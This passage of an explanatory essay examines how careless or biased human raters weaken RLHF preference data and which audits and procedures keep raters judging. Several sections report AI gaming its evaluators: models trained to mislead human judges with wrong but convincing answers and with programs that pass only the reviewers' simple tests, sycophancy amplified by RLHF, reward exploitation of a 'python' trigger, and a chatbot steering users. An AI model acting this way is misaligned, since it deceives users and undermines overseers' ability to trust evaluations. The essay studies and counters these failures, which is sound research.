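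Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with AI models and scored the replies out of 100. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases into four types.

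| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

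The types are the researchers' interpretation of the scores. They chose the 15-point threshold and the categories, and they sorted cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first type because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But the rater may have had one, such as finding a cheerful greeting tiresome the third time. The 44 cases exclude every repeat that the rater scored consistently, so they can't show how common any type is.

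Rewording an item tests whether a rater's verdict depends on phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts seemed to make the same request in different words. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

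Deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing takes judgement, and one researcher made that decision here. On average, people scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, perhaps because maximising power sounds more like an engineer's legitimate aim. If so, some of the "inconsistent" raters had noticed a difference that the researcher thought unimportant.

### The 18.6% figure

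Ghafouri and colleagues used the same data to measure rater consistency without relying on repeated or reworded items. They compared how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied among random sets of prompts. They then split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five and took the majority verdict on harm. Dropping the inconsistent raters flipped that verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

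Their appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Together, the two counts make 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. If it does, it overstates the effect of dropping the less consistent raters.

The measure of consistency is also questionable because it is based on how little a rater's scores vary within a theme, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about crime counts as more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about how burglar alarms work and 90 to a request for help disabling one, although the second rater is probably reading more closely. This could partly explain why the consistent half gave scores about 13 points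 higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

### How often careful raters repeat themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of pairwise choices. Participants compared ChatGPT-style replies to their own past questions, and ten judged some of the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the gap could be chance because there were so few comparisons. The scale had a middle option, so some changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

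These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have known what they wanted. A result of 68% sounds poor, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts that people will often contradict themselves on close pairs. If a rater picks reply A with probability p each time, independently, two verdicts match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers the higher-reward response with probability 0.73 when the reward gap is 1. If the rater judges the same pair twice independently, the two verdicts match only 61% of the time. With a probability of 0.8, they match 68% of the time. A company therefore shouldn't treat every changed verdict as carelessness, and should expect more changes on close pairs.

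Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% adds only about 5% to the cost, but 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency. A rater who would match their first answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily match it on 12 to 19 of the 20, while a rater who guesses would match on 12 or more about a quarter of the time.

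### Changing something on the second showing

A rater who consistently applies the wrong rule will pass any number of identical repeats. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "long" will choose the longer reply every time. Even a rater who always clicks on the left-hand reply will pass.

Repeated items reveal more about raters when they are slightly altered. If the company swaps the positions of the two replies, a rater who always clicks left will contradict their earlier verdict. Adding empty sentences to the shorter reply until it is the longer one may catch a rater who always picks the longer reply.

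The company can also reverse a suggested answer when it shows a pair again. In the earlier example, raters copy a suggestion half the time and otherwise judge for themselves. If their own judgement of a pair never changes, they will change their verdict 20% of the time when the suggestion stays the same and 50% of the time when it is reversed. Raters who ignore suggestions would change equally often in both cases, so the difference measures the suggestion's influence, and nobody needs to know which reply is better.

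### Swapping a rater's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) changed the record of raters' choices instead of the items. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. After some of the choices, a new page showed the reply they had selected and asked them to justify the choice in writing. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

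People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). AI models sorted the justifications by which reply each one described, with some manual checking.

| What people wrote after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the reply on the page | 21% |
| Remarks too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

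In one case, a person chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a reply that said Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

Companies sometimes ask raters to justify their choices to make sure that they are thinking. Wu's results are a good reason to distrust this check. In about a fifth of the swaps, people gave specific reasons for preferring a reply they had rejected moments before. A plausible justification can show that the rater read the reply on the page, but not that those reasons led to the choice. The vague remarks, such as "Good response. I like it", don't show even that the rater read it.

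The experiment leaves open whether the first choices were informative. People made them with both replies in view, before any swap, and the swap only tested whether they remembered the choice and were willing to object. Someone can choose well and then forget which of two similar texts they picked. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. When a justification could be matched to one reply, it fitted the original choice 62% of the time.

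Wu has more direct evidence about the first choices, which matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. This agreement is weak but, over about 1,000 choices, very unlikely to be luck. The earlier labels are unreliable too, so we can't tell from this figure how often Wu's participants were right.

A company can't rely on raters to spot errors in its records. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

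### Seeded errors

A company can plant an error, such as a wrong date, in an otherwise good reply and measure how often raters notice it. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands was an audit of this kind.

When raters give scores or safety flags, the company can count how often they mark the fault. When raters choose between two replies, the company should put the fault in the stronger one, because most raters would reject the weaker one anyway and their choices wouldn't show whether they noticed the fault. It should also show the clean version of the stronger reply to other raters. If 85% prefer the clean version to its rival but only 40% prefer the faulty one, many raters must have noticed the fault.

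The company can also deliberately suggest the worse reply for some items. If raters who see the suggestion choose that reply much more often than unassisted raters do, they are following the suggestion despite the evidence in front of them.

A common use would be to check whether a new procedure, such as a time limit, makes raters less vigilant. The company gives seeded errors to one group working the old way and another working the new way. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the detection rates it wants to tell apart, and $\bar p$ their average. The number of seeded errors each group needs is

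$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real.

| Fall in detection | Seeded errors per group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 23 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 |

An audit with 20 or 30 seeded errors in each group would catch a collapse in vigilance, but it would often miss a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%, which doubles the number of errors that get through.

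The formula assumes that results are independent, but some raters are more careful than others, so results from the same rater are correlated. If each rater sees eight seeded errors and that correlation is just 0.1, the number of results needed rises from 82 to about 140. Collecting 82 results before a change and 82 after it from a single rater would take about eight weeks if the rater labels 1,000 items a week and 2% of them are seeded.

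Planting more errors would speed up the audit, but it may also distort the results by making raters more alert than usual, since people find errors more easily when errors are common. The company also has to count objections to replies without errors, because a rater who objects to everything will catch every planted error. It should keep the altered items out of the training data.

Seeded errors test only whether raters catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. A rater who has learned to check dates may still miss a bad argument. Many aspects of quality, such as whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere, are hard to damage in a way everyone would call an error.

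### Second review

A company can also have an expert relabel some of a rater's items, which requires no planted items. But careful people disagree about close pairs, so the company learns very little about the rater from one disagreement.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimated how many labels an expert would have to check to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. For three of their four datasets, doing this with reasonable accuracy took between 100 and 500 labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, required far fewer. They point out that a company that could pay for this much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

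The paper recommends repeat items instead, because comparing raters' choices with their own earlier ones avoids differences in taste between people. Whether this works better depends on how often careful raters repeat their choices. Suppose a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 73% of the time and repeats 90% of their own choices. By the paper's formulas, a rater who guesses on a fifth of items will agree with the expert 68.4% of the time and repeat 82% of their choices. Detecting the guessing at the same 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 750 expert checks but only about 130 repeats.

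If attentive raters repeat only 68% of their choices, as in the small retest, the company would need about 1,340 repeated items, and expert review would be the better option. The retest had only ten people, far too few to show which figure is realistic. A company could find out by measuring how often its most trusted raters make the same choice when they see an item again.

A second review works best when the reviewer doesn't see the first verdict. Otherwise the reviewer may approve it without much thought, as with any other suggested answer. A blind reviewer who applies the same rule as the rater will still make the same mistakes. To learn whether the labels contain any information beyond the rule, the company would need the verdict-swapping test that Alur and colleagues used on doctors.

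Reviewers and raters may also share a state of mind, such as stress. One recent proposal is to audit preference data for the effects of stress. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might start to prefer different replies, and if many of them shift in the same direction, averaging their labels won't remove the bias. The proposal includes testable predictions and a pilot study plan, but no evidence that the effect exists. A company could start by giving raters the same items before and after a period of distressing work, and giving those items to a comparison group doing ordinary work.

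### Paying raters by audit results

A company that scores raters may want to pay them accordingly, most simply with a bonus for passing a set of gold items. Liu, Cai and colleagues modelled how a self-interested rater would respond. With a fixed pass mark, more gold items make it safer to work only slightly harder than the mark requires, so the rater puts in less effort. The company therefore gains less from adding gold items than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

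In the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a company does better with pay proportional to the score than with a pass-or-fail bonus, because the rater has no pass mark to aim for. Quadrupling the number of monitored items cuts the company's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about half under a pass-or-fail bonus. These are mathematical results about how losses shrink as the number of items grows, and real raters may not calculate as precisely as the model assumes.

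Peer scoring avoids the cost of gold items by paying raters according to how their answers compare with other raters'. Paying for simple agreement is easy to exploit, because raters can all agree by always clicking the left-hand reply. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes peer prediction, a more sophisticated family of schemes that takes account of how raters form their beliefs. Some versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, so always clicking left earns nothing.

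Like kappa, this correction fails when raters share a rule. Suppose the longer reply is on the left half the time, and two raters always pick the longer one. They agree on every pair, and chance agreement is 50%, so each scores 0.5. Two of the independent raters from the earlier panel, who read the replies and agree on 62.5% of pairs, each score 0.125, a quarter as much.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that the problem is general. Their main example is students grading one another's essays, where length and grammatical mistakes are easy to see. If raters can coordinate on signals that take this little effort to observe, no scheme that relies only on their reports and has no prior knowledge of how the signals behave can guarantee that honest effort earns the highest reward. Raters don't always coordinate, however.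 In experiments with peer prediction, some groups reported truthfully, while another settled on uninformative answers. But preference raters can coordinate without speaking to each other if the company has given them all the same rule.

Researchers have since designed schemes to resist low-effort signals. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes one that pays careful raters for correctly predicting the low-effort signals that less careful raters would report.

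Gao and colleagues favour a simpler scheme in which a trusted reviewer labels a random share of items, the rater earns a bonus for matching the reviewer, and pay for the rest is flat. They proved that this scheme gives raters a stronger reason to be honest than a mixture of peer scoring and trusted review does, and that it needs fewer trusted reviews. The proof relies on a condition that all the peer schemes they examined satisfy. An earlier version of the scheme worked well over three years in a large university class.

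Bonuses may have to be large on close pairs. Suppose reading properly takes effort that a rater values at 50 cents per item, and the company checks one item in ten. If a careful rater matches the reviewer 73% of the time and a rater who only applies the rule matches 60% of the time, careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by 1.3 percentage points per item. The bonus would have to exceed $38 to make the effort worthwhile. On factual questions, where a careful rater might match 95% of the time, about $14 would be enough.

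The supervisor's workload grows with the number of raters. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes arranging raters in layers, where the supervisor checks only the top layer and each layer checks the one below. This keeps the supervisor's work manageable but makes the supervisor's standard more important. If the supervisor settles close pairs by looking for a citation, every layer below has a financial reason to do the same.

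## What weakened labels do to the trained model

Audits miss some careless labels, which then go into the training data. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if many raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

### Random errors weaken preferences

Suppose careful raters would prefer reply A to reply B with probability P, and random slips reverse a fraction e of their labels. A label then favours A with probability

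$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

If raters prefer one reply 80% of the time and random slips flip 20% of their labels, that reply gets 68% of the labels, and the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model infers falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Random slips weaken every preference in this way. But as long as they flip fewer than half of the labels, the preferred reply still gets the majority, and with enough labels the reward model can still rank the replies correctly.

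It may need many more labels, though. Measuring a close preference with the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many, which is 2.8 times as many if e is 20% and 25 times as many if e is 40%.

A developer who knows e can also correct for it. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The formula subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2e. When e is one half, the labels are random and no correction can help. The formula also assumes that raters are equally likely to err on every pair.

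### Shared errors create preferences

Suppose careful raters pick the better reply 70% of the time, but 30% of raters do something else. The table shows how often the labels favour the better reply.

| What the 30% do | Better reply is longer | Better reply is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 70% | 70% |
| Guess | 64% | 64% |
| Pick the longer reply | 79% | 49% |

Guessing lowers both figures but leaves them above 50%. When 30% of raters always pick the longer reply, more than half of the labels favour the worse reply whenever it is longer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the last row would add 0.64 to a reply's reward for being better and 0.68 for being longer.

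Training can turn a much smaller bias into a large change in behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a case in which 20% of labels come from raters whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain style. If two replies were evenly matched, the one in that style would now win 53% of the time, and its reward would rise by 0.12 relative to the other. In the ideal version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by

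$$\exp(0.12/\lambda)$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If λ is 0.1, a model that wrote the two replies equally often will now write the favoured one 77% of the time. If λ is 0.05, the figure is 92%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system. Training amplifies good preferences in the same way, which is why developers use it.

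*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this process affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It proves that a small amount of training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Raters can prefer agreement on most pairs without causing this. If they prefer it 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 10% of the time on a tenth, the strong preference for correction on the tenth outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

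They then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scored of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The scores don't prove that raters favoured agreement, because a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones may also give a confident wrong answer a high score.

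### Experiments with flipped labels

Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs after reversing some of the labels. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected replies halved in the smaller model when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger model when about 33% were.

The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell much more slowly.

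| Labels flipped at random | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to chance |

The formula for P′ predicts this pattern, because accuracy depends only on the order of replies, which random flips mostly preserve even as they shrink reward gaps. A halved gap therefore doesn't mean that a reward model is half as useful. But accuracy doesn't reflect some of the damage. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on unaltered labels about 20% of the time.

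Random flips also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half flipped, the labels contained no information about which reply was better, but the model still tended to rank longer replies higher.

To test the effect on a chatbot's replies, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on unaltered labels judged the picks. With half the labels flipped, the chosen replies were no better than replies picked at random, even though the faulty reward model's top score kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. This would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watches only these scores can't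 tell whether the replies are improving. The test had no human judges, so it measures how far each reward model departed from the one trained on the original labels.

Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models by flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact. Wu argues that pairs with small gaps contribute most to what a reward model learns.

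This result is surprising, because reversing the labels on a pair that raters would split 55 to 45 only changes the split to 45 to 55, while reversing them on a pair that raters would split 90 to 10 teaches the reward model to strongly prefer the response most raters reject. Someone should replicate the experiment before developers conclude that mistakes on close pairs are the most harmful.

Other studies found that reward models tolerate many random errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested four datasets and models with up to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped, although the models' predictions moved closer to 50%. With 30% flipped, most models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, but one trained on Anthropic's data kept only 79% of its best. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, it fell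 to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model performed close to normally when 25% of its labels were random. A uniform shift in how raters used the scale also did little harm. So a shared error doesn't necessarily distort a reward model, because if every rater becomes one point stricter about every reply, the differences between replies stay the same.

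Robustness also depends on the training method. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tested methods for learning simulated control tasks from preferences. Its own method remained stable when up to 20% of the labels were wrong, while some others performed as much as 73% worse on certain datasets.

### How real mistakes differ from random flips

If a rater stops reading and guesses, they are still right half the time, so flipping 16% of labels has the same effect as having raters guess on about a third of them, and flipping 33% has the same effect as guessing on two thirds. If complacency only meant guessing, Wu's larger model could tolerate a lot of it.

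Complacent raters may copy a suggestion or follow a rule, such as preferring replies with citations, instead of guessing. Their mistakes then occur wherever the suggestion or rule is wrong, and a reward model can learn that pattern. Flipping labels at random can't reproduce it, because the flipped labels are equally likely to favour a reply with a citation or one without.

Real mistakes also depend on the pair being compared. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flips whose probability depends on features of the pair. This kind of simulation is more realistic, but it does not show which features matter when a rater gets tired or follows a checklist.

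The labels in these experiments already contained an unknown number of mistakes before any were flipped. Wu estimates that 10–15% of Anthropic's labels were wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the figure at 39%.

The clearest evidence on errors that a model can exploit comes from automatic checkers, which reward a language model for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their frequency. In one study, a model still learned mathematics after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, reaching 72% accuracy compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so even random errors can do harm.

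In another study, researchers made a checker wrongly reward answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because using the word was easier than doing the sum. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

A reward model trained on rule-following raters could have the same weakness. If it rewards citations, a chatbot can get a higher score by adding citations than by checking facts. This is an analogy, however, and no experiment seems to have compared chatbots trained on labels from attentive raters with those trained on labels from complacent ones.

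### Models that learn to convince raters

Training can also teach a model to exploit what raters fail to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs.

People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of nearly 4,000 words, so they couldn't read it all. They had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and the other using a reward model based on human judgements of similar answers.

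| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct. People used the full three minutes on answers from both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

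The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to exploit a fixed checking procedure. In a trial run, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read but often passed the tests people tried. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before this training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test. When they instead rewarded models for being correct, the outputs became more correct and misled people far less often.

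Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

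Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering, but accuracy stayed close to chance when they shortened the passages again. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

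The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is true of some rating jobs, but the figures in the table shouldn't be treated as typical of RLHF. Together, the two studies suggest that training favours persuasion when the reward can't depend on the facts, and can favour accuracy when it does. A rater with five minutes to check a long report may be closer to the first case.

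### When rules train models as well as people do

Labels from a rule can also be good training data. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In one version, a majority vote of 50 people picked the better video clip in each pair, and in the other, a formula written for the task did.

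The table compares the results. A score of 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained directly on the formula.

| Task | First-round labels that matched | Score after one round (people / formula) | Score after the last round (people / formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

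People's labels worked better at first, perhaps because people could mark two equally bad clips as a tie, while the formula always picked a winner. The two versions then did about equally well until the last round of labels, after which the version trained on the formula's labels did better. By then the figure was moving well, and people may have struggled to see the remaining faults. One figure that people had trained to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground.

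The scores favour training on the formula's labels, because the researchers used the same formula to measure success. A figure that moved in a way people preferred could have scored badly. Still, the results for running show that two sets of labels can match only 58% of the time yet train almost equally good behaviour.

Training on only the first-round pairs that people agreed on most gave lower scores than training on random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), though not for running. Keeping only pairs that everyone finds easy may leave out the comparisons the reward model would learn most from.

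Christiano and colleagues found something similar with Atari games in 2017. On most games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, labels based on the game's score. A set of human labels was often about as useful as a set of score-based labels 40% smaller.

In all these tasks, the rule came from the same formula or score that defined success. A chatbot developer has no such formula for scoring a letter of condolence, and a rule such as "prefer the longer reply" is a much poorer substitute.

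## Procedures that keep raters judging

A fixed procedure can protect a rater's judgement as well as replace it. For example, a form can hide the AI's suggested winner until the rater has picked a reply. But most evidence on such procedures comes from other work, such as reading medical images or searching luggage, and researchers have tested very few of them on preference labels.

| Procedure | What it guards against | Evidence |
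|---|---|---|
| Verdict before suggestion | Copying the AI | Borrowed from nutrition, court cases and pathology |
| Suggestions withheld at random | Copying that nobody notices | Mostly borrowed from text labelling, with some preference items |
| Tie and "unsure" options | Made-up preferences | Preference labels and simulations |
| Criteria first, overall verdict last | Snap judgements and the halo effect | Borrowed from interviews |
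| Departures from a rule with a reason | Rules that don't fit the case | Borrowed from text labelling |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Missing rare faults | Borrowed from visual search |
| Rotation and breaks | Fatigue and stress | No test on preference labels |

### A verdict before the suggestion

The most direct defence against copying is to make raters choose before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to stop people accepting suggestions without thinking. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the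 suggestion.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion after a forcing step | Suggestion straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 27% | 8% |
| All meals | 42% | 57% | 56% |

The forcing designs undid a little less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so people who had to stop and think must have done slightly worse on the meals the AI got right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included picking a good replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited.

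In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order alone. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. The table shows how many people were right about the third case.

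| | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's assessment on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's wrong assessment, after which their lead was no longer significant. Only 10 of these 74 people ended up agreeing with the AI, but another 32 settled on "medium".

A company that makes raters choose before seeing advice should store both their first and final verdicts, because the difference between the two measures how much the rater relied on the advice. Experiments on advice commonly do this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard layout, in which a person gives a verdict, sees the advice and then gives a final verdict.

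People who judge before seeing the AI's assessment won't always be more accurate. Agudo and colleagues found that when the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. They also cite an experiment on pre-trial risk in which the most accurate group gave estimates both before and after seeing an algorithm's figure. But a company can still collect independent human verdicts, because it already has the AI's answer and can combine the two later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests combining separate human and AI labels, and warns that raters who get the AI's answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

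Time pressure weakens the protection that raters get from judging alone first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their first estimate had a weight of 0.57 in their final estimate, and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

Newer tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7%. People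 who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a benefit from writing. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric emergencies, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

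Raters should probably read both replies in full before they see any AI comment. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of a product swayed people's ratings more when they saw it before other users' reviews than after. The user reviews had the same influence in either order.

A comment that describes a problem may also do less harm than one that says which response is better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending the police. Recommendations from a biased AI changed their decisions, but descriptive flags from the same AI did not. But raters may ignore the milder kinds of help. Jain and colleagues found that search results alone, or a debate between AI models, neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it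 was wrong.

### Suggestions withheld at random

If every rater sees a suggestion on every comparison, the company can't tell how many verdicts the suggestions changed. To find out, it can hide the suggestion on a random share of comparisons and check whether raters' verdicts match it less often there. In the earlier example of five raters, verdicts would match a hidden suggestion 60% of the time. If raters copied visible suggestions half the time and judged for themselves otherwise, their verdicts would match 80% of the time.

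The comparisons that raters judge without AI advice have to be chosen at random. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI gave advice on six of eight tasks and displayed "No advice available" on the other two, which the researchers picked at random from the middle four. If the AI had withheld advice according to some rule, people might have reacted to the rule. A company that withheld suggestions only when the AI's confidence was low would have a further problem, because its unassisted comparisons would be the hardest ones.

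On unassisted comparisons, raters lose whatever benefit the help provides. Their judgments may also be less independent than they look, because people can pick up an AI's biases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of dark and light cells. On the kind of image that the AI consistently got wrong, people with its help made errors 32–35% of the time, compared with 4% for unassisted people. In a later phase, the error rates on these images were 15% for people from the AI groups who had read a warning about AI errors, 24% for those who hadn't, and 6% for people who had never had help. A company should therefore have a few raters who never see suggestions.

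### Ties and "unsure"

A rater who sees no difference between two replies must still choose one if the form doesn't allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes that guidelines for raters typically ruled out ties. Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the pattern of answers.

On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, people can declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models, and ties became rarer as the gap between models widened. We would expect this pattern if people mostly use the option honestly.

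Leaving out the option distorts what a reward model learns. In a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

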